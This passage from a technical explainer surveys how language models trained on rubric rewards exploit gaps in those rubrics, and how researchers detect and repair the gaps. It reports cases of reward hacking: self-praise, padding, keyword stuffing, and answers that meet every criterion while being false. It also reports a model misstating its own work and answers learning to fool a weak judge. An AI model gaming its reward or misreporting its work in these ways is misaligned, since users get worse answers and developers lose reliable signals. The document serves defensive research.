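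The same noise can weaken the protection of accuracy when only one criterion covers it. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria, so they would drop one of the four on the full rice checklist. On a quarter of the steps, they would drop the criterion for correct advice, and the wrong answer would score 1.0 while the right one scored 0.4.

Near-duplicate criteria cause the opposite problem. If three criteria all reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

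The test questions had their own criteria, so some of the gains may involve qualities that the training checklists left out. The largest medical gain was in attention to the user's context, where the share of criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. But Yang and colleagues designed their method to reduce reward hacking, which they define as catering to the training judge. They also ran each condition only once.

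### Finding the missing criterion

#### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can look for gaps in their rubric by trying to cheat it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several language-model agents. One writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault, another agent revises the rubric to catch it, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

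In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for factual accuracy.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers in full. The improvement didn't come from longer checklists, as the average rubric on one group of tests grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

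Yang and colleagues then trained three models on 2,000 user queries, using rewards from rubrics made by several methods. The models trained on repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures. All of those measures relied on GPT-4.1's judgements of quality, so they don't show separately whether accuracy improved. The method also needs many calls to a language model for each rubric, and it can't repair a fault that its judge misses. If the judge marks the claim that thorough reheating makes old rice safe as correct, the method will count the attack with that dangerous answer as a failure.

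*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) suggests that automatically written rubrics often have gaps of this kind. It sets impossible tasks, specifies which claims an answer may and may not make, and tests whether a rubric scores an honest answer above one designed to exploit the rubric. On 45 of the hardest cases, exploits succeeded 36% of the time against rubrics from the best generator, but never against rubrics based faithfully on the list of permitted claims. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers verify an exploit. For one generator, different ways of verifying exploits gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same rubrics and answers.

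#### Clarifying criteria between stages

*MetaRubric* revises rubrics during training, but mainly to make existing criteria clearer. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. For example, if the rubric says an answer should consider the patient's location, a judge may accept a general remark about regional differences when the answer should have asked where the patient lives.

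Between training stages, a language model rewrites ambiguous criteria. The developers accept a change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges and keeps the original requirement. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails most often. Neither the rewriting nor the reweighting can add a quality that the original rubric left out.

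Another part of MetaRubric's reward can protect a quality that the rubric leaves out. Besides checking each criterion, the judge scores how well the evidence supports the whole answer, and the rubric score can't exceed that support score. The reward then drops if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. On the shortened rice checklist, the wrong answer scores 1.0, but a support score of 0.2 would cap it at 0.2. The right answer, if fully supported, would keep its 0.4 and beat the wrong answer. The cap protects accuracy, provided that the judge can check the facts, from its own knowledge or a document.

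Models trained with MetaRubric were 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a biomedical test, than models trained with the same basic algorithm and an unchanging judge. Their lead over the best rival algorithm for each model was only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Removing the evidence checks, including the cap, lowered scores by 1.2 points on the accuracy part of a hard medical benchmark and by 2.6 points on a dental one. Each result comes from a single training run.

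#### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Some faults appear only after training has started. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that praises its own answers, such as by announcing that the advice that follows is the most relevant. A checklist written in advance is unlikely to forbid that.

For each question, one method compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. One new criterion required the answer to avoid listing too many things.

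Rezaei and colleagues also put a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead a training step. If $g_U$ is the update under the complete set of criteria and $g_R$ the update under the current rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\; \|w_I\|_1$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The second, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the total weight of the missing criteria. Leaving "the advice is correct" off the rice checklist makes that weight 5, while leaving off "has a warm tone" makes it 1. Adding the missing criterion with the most weight lowers the limit the most. But this is an upper limit, so we can't tell from it how large the error is or whether it hurts accuracy.

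Training Qwen2.5-7B with the growing rubrics raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, to 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for rubrics people had written in advance. Correcting for length reduced the gap to 2.4 points (30.4% against 28.0%). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, accuracy was 38.1% against 36.2%.

An option that takes less work is to add the same general requirements to every checklist. When Rezaei and colleagues tried this, the AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly to 44.4%, and accuracy on GPQA was 36.6%. The new criteria seem to have helped partly because they were specific to each question. However, comparing answers can reveal only faults that some answers have and others lack. If both versions of the model give the same wrong advice about rice, comparing their answers won't produce a criterion that catches it.

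### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

A narrow rubric can also be part of the solution. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties.

The reward for the main answer combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty and does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing reward.

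In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the lengths right. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak, easily fooled judge. The main answers increasingly fooled the judge and became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI thinks this is because an honest account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

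Kane's distinction between a score's meaning and its use explains why the narrow rubric is harmless here. The reward for a confession doesn't depend on whether it is friendly or useful as advice, but nobody uses it as advice, since it is meant to help developers learn what went wrong.

Confessions measure honesty about what the model believes it did, so they can miss errors that the model doesn't know about. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than deceit. A model that believes reheating destroys the toxins could recommend eating the rice and honestly report no errors. OpenAI also notes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", so a developer still has to act on them. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

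### Detecting drift

#### Editing answers before training

Developers can test a reward before they train on it by changing answers in known ways and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped without rewording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
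| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, while mentioning one extra item added over seven points. Running this test would have given good reason to expect problems.

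For accuracy, the equivalent edit replaces a true statement with a false one of the same length and tone. If the reward barely changes, it doesn't depend directly on accuracy, but training may still change accuracy if it is correlated with something the reward does depend on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecasts of length failed for this reason when they relied on edits alone. Developers should therefore also sample several answers to each question and check whether the accurate ones receive higher or lower rewards.

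#### Checking during training

A covariance measured at the start of training can change sign later, so developers also need to score the excluded quality directly during training. This requires questions that the model doesn't train on and, if the quality is accuracy, reliable reference answers. The questions should include situations where the quality is most at risk, such as users stating a false belief to a model trained for warmth.

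The checks have to be frequent. In a repeat of the weighted-sum experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the stronger judge's scores rose until about step 240 before they declined. A single test at the end would have shown the damage in both cases but not the best point to stop.

Frequent checks with a better judge are expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. They also needed enough questions to tell drift from chance. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a test of 300 questions has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the test can easily miss small declines.

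A stronger judge can be biased too. A constant bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't produce a decline. But if the judge scores long answers lower and the model's answers keep getting longer, the scores can fall without any loss of accuracy. Reference answers and human checks on a sample help to rule this out.

#### Judging without the rubric

Developers can find qualities that nobody thought to measure by asking judges to compare answers from before and after training, without showing them the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to separate gaps in the rubric from mistakes in applying it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in four subjects with two judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum.

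| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges noticed the damage in medicine, and both found that training had improved writing. They disagreed almost completely in science, so a developer using only one judge would have been confident in whichever conclusion it gave. When judges disagree this much, someone with the relevant expertise needs to read the answers.

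#### Practising on a known fault

Developers rarely know exactly when a model starts to exploit its reward, which makes it hard to evaluate a warning system. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by deliberately giving answers a bonus of 0.5 for a useless feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and recording the reward with and without the bonus.

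Exploitation was counted as having started once the gap between the two rewards had grown past a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. This happened in six of eight training runs, between steps 68 and 478. Models trained with the bonus did worse on the task they had trained for than a model trained without it. The largest loss was on HealthBench, where the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 and the one trained without a bonus scored 47.4.

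The researchers looked for an early warning in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the useless feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones. Exploitation started between steps 68 and 116 in the two runs with ratios just above 1, but only after step 450 in the two with ratios below 0.6. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the covariance formula. A useless feature that accompanies good answers is also easy to miss, because the answers may still be improving while it spreads.
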